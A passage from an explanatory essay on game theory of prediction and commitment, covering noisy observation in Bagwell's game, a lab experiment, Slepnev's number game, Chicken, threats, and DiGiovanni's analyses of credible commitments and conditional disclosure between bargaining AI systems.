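| No commitment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| Low commitment | 10% | 62.5% | 0% | 4.125 |
| High commitment | 90% | 100% | 37.5% | 4.875 |

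In the high-commitment equilibrium, if the leader plays S, the follower plays S with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.9375, and the leader earns 3 + 2 × 0.9375 = 4.875. If the leader plays C, the follower plays S with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.4375, and the leader again earns 4 + 2 × 0.4375 = 4.875. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.5, which equals *K*/*M*. As in the trust game, the follower acts on its information just often enough to leave the leader indifferent. Turocy finds that the high-commitment equilibrium exists only if the signal is right at least three times in four, the accuracy at which *J* equals 0.5.

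The follower averages 2.1 in this equilibrium, the same as if it ignored the signal and always played S, so it would give up no payoff to see the signal. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reports that Várdy showed in 2004 that if the follower must give up any payoff, however small, to observe the leader, commitment is worthless in every equilibrium where neither player randomizes.

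Random choices can solve this problem too, in the same way as in the trust game. Suppose Bagwell's follower can pay 0.1 for a perfect view of the leader's move. If the leader plays S 90 percent of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S, neither can gain by changing strategy, and the leader earns the full 5. Similarly, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that a leader in a contest can keep the full value of commitment when the follower chooses how accurate a signal to buy. But randomising doesn't always work. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, including models of firms that set quantities or prices, a small cost of observation leaves equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could see nothing. Commitment regains its value in these games if the players are not fully rational.

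### An experiment with noisy signals

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the rival predictions with 120 economics students. Its game had the same structure as Bagwell's, with a *K*/*M* of 0.5. Each treatment had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy treatments, participants drew numbered chips to determine whether the signal was correct. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders played S.

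| Chance of a wrong signal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

In Bagwell's definite equilibrium, leaders stop playing S as soon as there is any noise. But with 1 percent noise, nearly all leaders were playing S by the last round. With 10 percent noise, most began with C, but the number playing S doubled over the five rounds. Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players behave more as van Damme and Hurkens expected. They attribute the drop in the noiseless treatment to boredom, since the players had understood the game by the second round. Part of the difference between treatments may therefore have little to do with noise.

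The followers' behaviour explains why leaders learned to play S. Over the five rounds with 10 percent noise, followers obeyed 49 of 52 "S" signals and 41 of 48 "C" signals. At these rates, playing S raised the chance that the follower would play S by about 0.64, more than the 0.5 needed to make S the leader's better choice. Obeying the signal also made sense for the followers, because the share of leaders playing S stayed between 35 and 70 percent, well inside the range where the signal is useful. In equilibrium, followers would ignore a "C" signal 37.5 percent of the time, but these followers ignored it only about 15 percent of the time. Followers who met the same leader repeatedly, or who knew that nearly all leaders played S, might have been less obedient.

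### What the subject has to believe about the predictor

The subject needs a rough estimate of *r*, the fraction of the time that the predictor acts on its information, and can't get one from a test of the predictor's accuracy. In Bagwell's game, a perfect predictor that looks half the time gives the leader the same incentive to play S as one that always looks and is right 75 percent of the time, since *r* × *J* is 0.5 for both.

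The predictor's motives also matter. If the predictor would act the same way whatever it foresaw, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, *r* is zero. Even a predictor that would treat one-boxers and two-boxers differently will look only if it expects a net benefit from looking. Suppose a lender loses $100 on each default and expects 5 percent of its applicants to default. If it would otherwise lend to everyone, a perfect credit check is worth at most $5 per applicant, and the lender will not buy one for $10. An applicant who knows only that the check is accurate could easily overestimate how much being a good borrower affects the lender's decision.

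Even if looking is free, the predictor has no reason to look unless it is unsure what it will find. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think it nearly always is unsure in practice, because nobody is completely certain of another person's preferences, beliefs or rationality. Some doubt of this kind can restore commitment without randomising. Suppose that 15 percent of leaders in Bagwell's game always play S, 15 percent always play C, and the signal is wrong 10 percent of the time. Whatever the other leaders do, the follower's initial probability of S lies between 0.15 and 0.85, so it always acts on the signal. Each of the other leaders then does best by playing S. If the signal were wrong 20 percent of the time, the two groups with fixed play would be too small to guarantee that the follower acts on it.

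A subject's reputation can therefore make the predictor less responsive. A follower who is 95 percent sure that the leader will play S treats a single contrary signal as a mistake, so a trusted leader can defect with little risk of a reaction. Conversely, if the leader comes from a group with a bad reputation and the follower initially gives S a probability of 5 percent, a signal of "S" raises this only to 32 percent, and the follower still plays C. A second, independent signal of "S" would raise it to 81 percent, so such a leader needs a predictor that is willing to look twice.

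The subject may also not know whether anyone is looking. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a follower who sees the leader's move perfectly with a fixed probability and otherwise sees nothing. The leader doesn't know whether the follower has seen the move. With Bagwell's payoffs, the leader can sustain S as a definite choice if it believes that probability is at least one half. Noise doesn't undermine this equilibrium, because a follower who sees the move sees it accurately.

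How often the predictor needs to look depends on the stakes. With Newcomb's usual sums, *K*/*M* is 0.001. If a self-interested predictor had to pay for a perfect look at a subject's policy, it could examine one subject in 1,000 and fill the box for everyone else, and subjects would gain nothing by planning to take both boxes. Subjects would still occasionally take both, just often enough to make looking worth the price.

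## Who gains in bargaining when one side predicts the other?

A predictor may do worse by predicting the other side, even when doing so takes no resources, as the simulator did in one of Kovařík and colleagues' games. This happens easily in bargaining, where both parties want a deal but disagree about how to divide the gains.

### Slepnev's number game

In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev described a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

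*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a human playing against a program that can fully simulate the human and follows updateless decision theory. The human doesn't know how the program works, but has heard that it predicts very well. If the human writes 9, the program will predict this and write 1, because $1 is better than nothing. The human therefore writes 9 and gets $9.

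Any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, so ordinary game theory doesn't determine who gets the larger share. When one player is known to predict perfectly, the other can choose between the equilibria. Brams and Kilgour give a general rule that in games with several equilibria, the predicted player should pick the one it likes best, since the predictor will play its side of that equilibrium. The human stops at 9 because if it demanded 10, the program would get nothing no matter what it wrote, and would have no reason to write 0.

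Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can harm an agent. The human has the same advantage as a player who moves first and whose move the other player can see. A reader of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post about a smaller version of the game, pointed out that the outcome would be the same if one player showed their number and left the room before the other wrote anything.

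Writing 9 is riskier if the program sometimes mispredicts the human. Suppose it correctly predicts a demand of 9 with probability *p*, and otherwise predicts 5 and writes 5. A human who writes 9 gets $9 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Writing 5 guarantees $5, because 5 is compatible with both numbers the program might write. Writing 9 is therefore better on average only when 9*p* > 5, which requires *p* to exceed 5/9, or about 0.56. Demands between 5 and 9 require a more accurate program, because the human risks the same $5 for a smaller gain.

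| Human writes | Program writes if it reads this correctly | Accuracy needed to beat writing 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 83.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 71.4% |
| 8 | 2 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 55.6% |

The human only needs the program to be right about people who make large demands. A program that predicted 9 for everybody would have a *J* of zero but would still give way to anyone who wrote 9.

The threshold also depends on the kind of mistakes the program makes. Suppose it sometimes misreads a number as one lower. It then asks for one dollar too much, and the deal fails whatever the human wrote. If the deal succeeds with probability *q*, writing 9 earns 9*q* on average and writing 5 earns 5*q*, so 9 is better at any accuracy.

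In the forum post's version, the numbers run from 0 to 3 and the main choice is between 1 and 2. Writing 2 earns $2*p* on average and writing 1 earns $1 for certain, so the threshold is 1/2. The post presents the game as a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but readers objected that it is closer to Chicken. In both this game and Chicken, a player does best by giving way if the opponent is certain not to, whereas defecting is always best in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

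### The paradox of omniscience

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the subject's rank first.

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Subject swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Subject drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A perfect predictor swerves if it foresees that the subject will drive on, and drives on if it foresees that the subject will swerve. The subject therefore gets 4 by driving on and 2 by swerving, so it drives on. This game is central to Brams's *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), which considers a player who knows in advance what the opponent will do.

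In Chicken, omniscience harms the predictor only if the opponent knows about it. An opponent who didn't know might swerve out of caution, giving the predictor its best outcome. The predictor therefore has a reason to hide its ability, whereas Israel in game 27 gained from a reputation for accurate forecasts.

Brams considers all 78 two-player games in which each player has two choices and strictly ranks the outcomes, including the 21 with an outcome that is best for both. In Chicken and five other games, a subject that knows the predictor is omniscient can get its best outcome while the predictor does worse. In two more, the subject gets only its second-best outcome, even though both players would prefer another. They can't reach that outcome because the subject avoids the choice that could lead to it. The predictor would foresee that choice and respond in a way that is even better for itself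 and worse for the subject.

Brams suggests that the predictor's loss could be seen as a drawback of knowing the future. His proposed remedy lets the players keep making moves and countermoves after their first choices. Jeff Jordan replies in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, and that omniscience isn't the only divine attribute that can be a strategic liability. Brams's remedy changes the rules, so it doesn't help a predictor that has to play the original game.

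The paradox doesn't require perfect prediction. With the ranks as payoffs, driving on earns the subject 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and swerving earns 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so driving on is better whenever the predictor's accuracy *p* is above 1/2. But a crash is usually far worse than losing face. If a crash is worth −100 to the subject and the other payoffs stay the same, driving on earns 4*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is better than swerving only if *p* exceeds 103/105, about 0.98. Against a predictor that is right 95 percent of the time, the subject should swerve, and the predictor will usually get its best outcome. When failure is very destructive, the predictor has to be nearly perfect before its skill becomes a disadvantage.

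### Threats

With a threat, the predictor makes the demand and the subject decides whether to yield. Suppose a threatener demands *D* from a victim and can inflict a larger harm *H*. It threatens only victims it predicts will yield, and always carries out the threat if the victim refuses. Let *p* be the chance that it predicts correctly, whichever policy the victim has.

A victim with a policy of yielding receives a threat with probability *p*, so its average loss is *pD*. A victim with a policy of refusing receives a threat only if the threatener misjudges it, so its average loss is (1 − *p*)*H*. Refusing is better when

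(1 − *p*)*H* < *pD*, which means *p* > *H*/(*H* + *D*).

| Harm as a multiple of the demand | Accuracy above which refusing is better |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% |

The first row fits an example from Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher can release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to a wealthy AI system, and the same amount to the researcher, unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the system will pay. If the researcher's predictions are 90 percent accurate, a policy of paying costs the system $90 million on average, and a policy of refusing costs it $15 million.

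Separate hit rates again give a more precise condition. If the threatener correctly identifies yielders with probability *h1* and refusers with probability *h2*, refusing is better when *h1*/(1 − *h2*) > *H*/*D*. Suppose *H* is ten times *D*. Hit rates of 0.5 for yielders and 0.96 for refusers give a ratio of 12.5, so refusing is better. Rates of 0.99 and 0.85 give a much higher *J* but a ratio of only 6.6, so yielding is better. For a victim who plans to refuse, the main concern is how often the threatener mistakes refusers for yielders.

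These calculations compare the victim's policies before the threatener makes its prediction. Once a threat has arrived, yielding costs *D* and refusing costs *H*, so a causal reasoner pays, while an updateless reasoner keeps to the policy it would have chosen in advance. Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal reasoner can fail to protect itself even when it has time. In their version, the researcher has the system's original source code, and the system can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A causal reasoner assumes that rewriting itself won't affect what the researcher concludes from the old code. If it is certain that the researcher expects payment, it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser, since refusing would cost it $50 million more than yielding. An updateless reasoner concludes that the researcher will foresee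 the rewrite from the old code, so it rewrites itself to refuse and receives no threat.

In practice, the first assumption to fail is probably that the threatener threatens only those it expects to yield. Sending a threat may take almost no effort, while studying a victim takes time, so threatening everybody can be easier. Refusers then receive as many threats as yielders and lose more from each one. Even a few threats against expected refusers can make yielding the better policy. If *H* is ten times *D* and predictions are 99 percent accurate, refusing stops being worthwhile once the threatener also threatens more than 9 percent of the victims it expects to refuse.

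The threatener also probably doesn't carry out every refused threat, which benefits the refuser. Once the victim has refused, hurting them may gain the threatener nothing, while using up its resources and risking punishment. If the threatener carries out only half of its refused threats, the threshold for *H* = 10*D* falls from 0.91 to 0.83. A threatener that loses a lot by carrying out threats has a reason to choose victims carefully, but also a reason to back down.

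### How the predictor can respond

In Slepnev's game, the program could protect itself by refusing unfair demands. Suppose it writes 5 against any demand above 5, and people know this. A human who writes 9 then earns nothing, and one who writes 5 earns $5. The program gives up $1 whenever it meets someone who writes 9 regardless. If a fraction *f* of people do that and the rest write 5, refusing earns the program 5(1 − *f*) dollars on average. If it always gave way, everyone would write 9 and it would earn $1. Refusing is therefore better as long as fewer than 80 percent of people write 9 regardless.

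The program doesn't have to refuse every time. If it gives way to a demand of 9 half the time, the human expects $4.50 from writing 9, which is still less than $5. Any rate below 5/9 is enough. This cutoff equals the accuracy threshold because the human loses the same amount whether the program fails to predict the demand or predicts it and refuses.

Refusing works only against someone whose demand depends on what they expect the program to do. The forum post concludes that the program should give way to an opponent that always makes the larger demand. One reader gave the example of a car with a rock on its accelerator, which would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Refusing to swerve would only cause a crash, because the rock can't respond to what the driver does. But a human could pretend to be just as unresponsive, so the program has to predict what the human would have demanded if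 the program were known to refuse.

The updateless program that Soares and Fallenstein describe doesn't refuse to write 1, because it searches for proofs of what each policy would earn. It can work out from the human's reasoning that the human will write 9, and then writing 1 is the best it can do. In effect, the program chooses before it observes anything but after it has calculated what the human will do.

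The program could also commit to 9 before the human chooses, and prove to the human that it has. But the human might do the same. The table shows what a player earns when each side either commits to 9 or waits and adapts. If both wait, they split the money equally.

| | Other player waits | Other player commits to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $5 | $1 |
| Commit to 9 | $9 | $0 |

This is another game of Chicken. If both players commit with the same probability and neither can gain by changing it, each commits 80 percent of the time. They fail to reach a deal 64 percent of the time and earn an average of $1.80 each, although each would get $5 if both waited.

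Each player would prefer to commit before the other does. People who study conflict between AI systems call this a commitment race. The earlier a player commits, the less it knows about the other player, so racing makes incompatible commitments more likely. Committing earlier doesn't ensure being first, because a player that can simulate the other can respond to a commitment before the other makes it.

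The program could instead avoid finding out what the human will write. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* distinguishes being scared to learn something from deciding in advance whether an action should depend on it. A program that could stick to such a decision could safely read the human's number. A program that always makes its best response to what it learns is safer if it doesn't look, but only if the human knows it hasn't looked. If the human wrongly thinks it has, the human writes 9, the program writes 5, and both get nothing.

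### DiGiovanni's three routes to a deal

The same reasoning applies when both sides can read each other. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, Anthony DiGiovanni considers two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each bargaining through a program that can respond to the other's program. He assumes that their commitments are fully credible and that they have overcome any problems caused by private information. He examines three ways they might try to guarantee compatible demands and finds that each can fail.

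Bob could look at Alice's program before he chooses his own, for example if she has registered it on a trusted server that he can consult. But Alice can make her program demand more if Bob has looked, and she has a reason to, because someone who looks first probably intends to adapt to what he sees. If her program can't detect whether Bob has looked, she could instead watch the server and commit to a high demand as soon as he looks.

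Bob therefore has to choose between a safe but poor deal and a risky one that may be better. Suppose that in Slepnev's game, Alice will demand $9 if Bob looks, leaving him $1. If he writes 5 without looking, he gets $5 as long as Alice writes 5 or less. He should stay ignorant if he thinks the chance of her doing so is above 20 percent, or above 73 percent if a failed deal also costs him $10. DiGiovanni likewise says that Bob's decision depends on his values, his tolerance for risk and his chances of winning a conflict.

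Alice's plan works only if Bob gives way after looking at her program. Before looking, he could try to commit to refusing any demand above 5. But Alice might already have committed to demanding 7, and Bob would then discover the clash too late to avoid it.

Bob could instead choose a program without looking at Alice's and have it compromise if necessary. The program would start with a high demand and lower it if it clashed with Alice's demand. Again, Alice can make her program demand more from a program that does this. If Bob's program starts at 7 but falls back to 3 when the demands clash, Alice can safely demand 7. If Bob expects this, he may prefer a program that never backs down.

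Alice and Bob might also coordinate without looking at each other's programs if they reason alike. Each would treat its own choice as determining the other's, or as strong evidence of it, and would make a fair demand. Some people expect all agents capable enough for high-stakes bargaining to converge on the same way of making decisions. DiGiovanni replies that two agents that follow the same decision theory may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence, or simplify their calculations differently. They may also have different information when they commit.

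DiGiovanni shows that the ability to make credible commitments doesn't guarantee a deal. He doesn't conclude that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is rational, and he doesn't estimate how often bargaining would fail.

DiGiovanni concludes that researchers shouldn't assume AI bargainers will play a Nash equilibrium, because each has a reason to commit before it knows what the other will do. Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict each other from past behaviour, but he argues that AI bargainers may not be able to do the same. Their past dealings may have involved lower stakes or different conditions, and Bob's beliefs about other bargainers may have changed since. Alice would have to decide how far Bob's earlier choices apply now, and the evidence may not settle this.

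### When bargainers can coordinate

DiGiovanni accepts that some agents may predict each other by examining their own reasoning. He suggests that rational agents may fall into several clusters and accurately predict only agents in their own cluster. Even some uncertainty about whether the other side is in the same cluster can leave room for agreement.

For example, suppose Bob believes with probability *s* that Alice reasons exactly as he does and will write the same number, and that otherwise she decides independently and writes either 1 or 5. Writing 5 earns Bob $5 in every case. Writing 9 earns him $9 only if Alice reasons differently and writes 1, so he can expect at most $9(1 − *s*). When *s* is at least 4/9, this is no more than $5, so Bob has no reason to write 9. If Alice has the same beliefs about Bob, she has no reason to write 9 either.

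This example is easy because the players' positions are identical and an equal split is an obvious choice. If Alice had contributed more to the prize or Bob needed the money more, they would also have to agree on which division was fair. Both could insist on a fair division and still make incompatible demands.

Programs that read each other, the subject of AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), face a similar difficulty. In Slepnev's game, a program could write 5 if the other program does, and otherwise write 10 so that neither gets anything. Two such programs could reach an equal split, but another pair could enforce a split of 6 and 4, or 9 and 1, in the same way. If one program requires an equal split and the other requires 6 for itself, they can fail to reach a deal even if each predicts the other perfectly.

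DiGiovanni describes a more careful kind of conditional commitment, the *renegotiation program*, that can make such failures less harmful. It can settle a clash without encouraging the other side to demand more. Suppose Bob's ordinary program always demands 7. His renegotiation program also demands 7, but if the demands clash, it offers to settle for 3 each, though only if Alice's program would have made the same demand of his ordinary program.

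If Alice's program demands $7 from both of Bob's programs and accepts the settlement, Alice and Bob each get $3 instead of nothing. If it would have settled for $3 against his ordinary program but demands $7 when it sees that he is willing to renegotiate, it fails the test. Bob's program then keeps demanding $7, and Alice gets nothing. If Bob instead offered a settlement of $5 each, Alice would earn more by causing a clash than by accepting $3 in the first place, so she would have a reason to demand $7 from everyone.

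DiGiovanni is interested in these programs as a way to achieve *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave no one worse off. He considers these improvements among the most promising ways to limit the damage from conflict between AI systems. They don't require Alice and Bob to agree on who should get the larger share, but Alice and Bob must still agree on what to do if they clash.

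### Disclosing private information on conditions

Bargaining can also fail because one side knows something important that the other doesn't. Suppose Alice and Bob are disputing $10 and will fight if they can't agree. Fighting costs each of them $1, and the winner takes the $10. Alice is either strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 percent chance. Bob considers the two equally likely.

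| | Alice expects from fighting | Bob expects from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is strong | $7 | $1 |
| Alice is weak | $3 | $5 |

Bob makes a single offer. If he offers Alice $7, she will accept whether she is strong or weak, and he keeps $3. If he offers $3, she will accept if she is weak, and they will fight if she is strong. Bob then gets $7 half the time and $1 the other half, for an average of $4, so he offers $3.

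Both would gain if a strong Alice could prove her strength and they agreed to give her $8 and Bob $2. But suppose that to prove it, she has to show Bob her defences, which would reduce her chance of winning to 50 percent. Fighting would then earn her only $4, so Bob could offer her just $4. She earns $7 by fighting without disclosing anything, so she keeps her strength secret.

Conditional disclosure can solve this problem. Alice's program could release the proof only if Bob's program had already committed to giving her $8 on receiving it. If Alice is strong, she and Bob each get $1 more than they would from fighting. If she is weak, she has nothing to disclose, and Bob can safely offer $3.

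DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study commitments of this kind in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Earlier work on programs that read each other mostly assumed that neither side had private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents can use conditional disclosure to reach outcomes that are efficient given the true facts, without a mediator.

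Conditional disclosure helps only with facts that Alice can prove. She may be able to show Bob her weapons, but not how much she would sacrifice to win. Conditional disclosure also doesn't determine how they should divide what they save by not fighting. If Alice is strong, any settlement that gives her between $7 and $9 is better for both than a fight. Her program might disclose her strength only in return for $8.50, while Bob's program offers at most $7.50. She would then disclose nothing, and they would fight though a deal would have been better for both.
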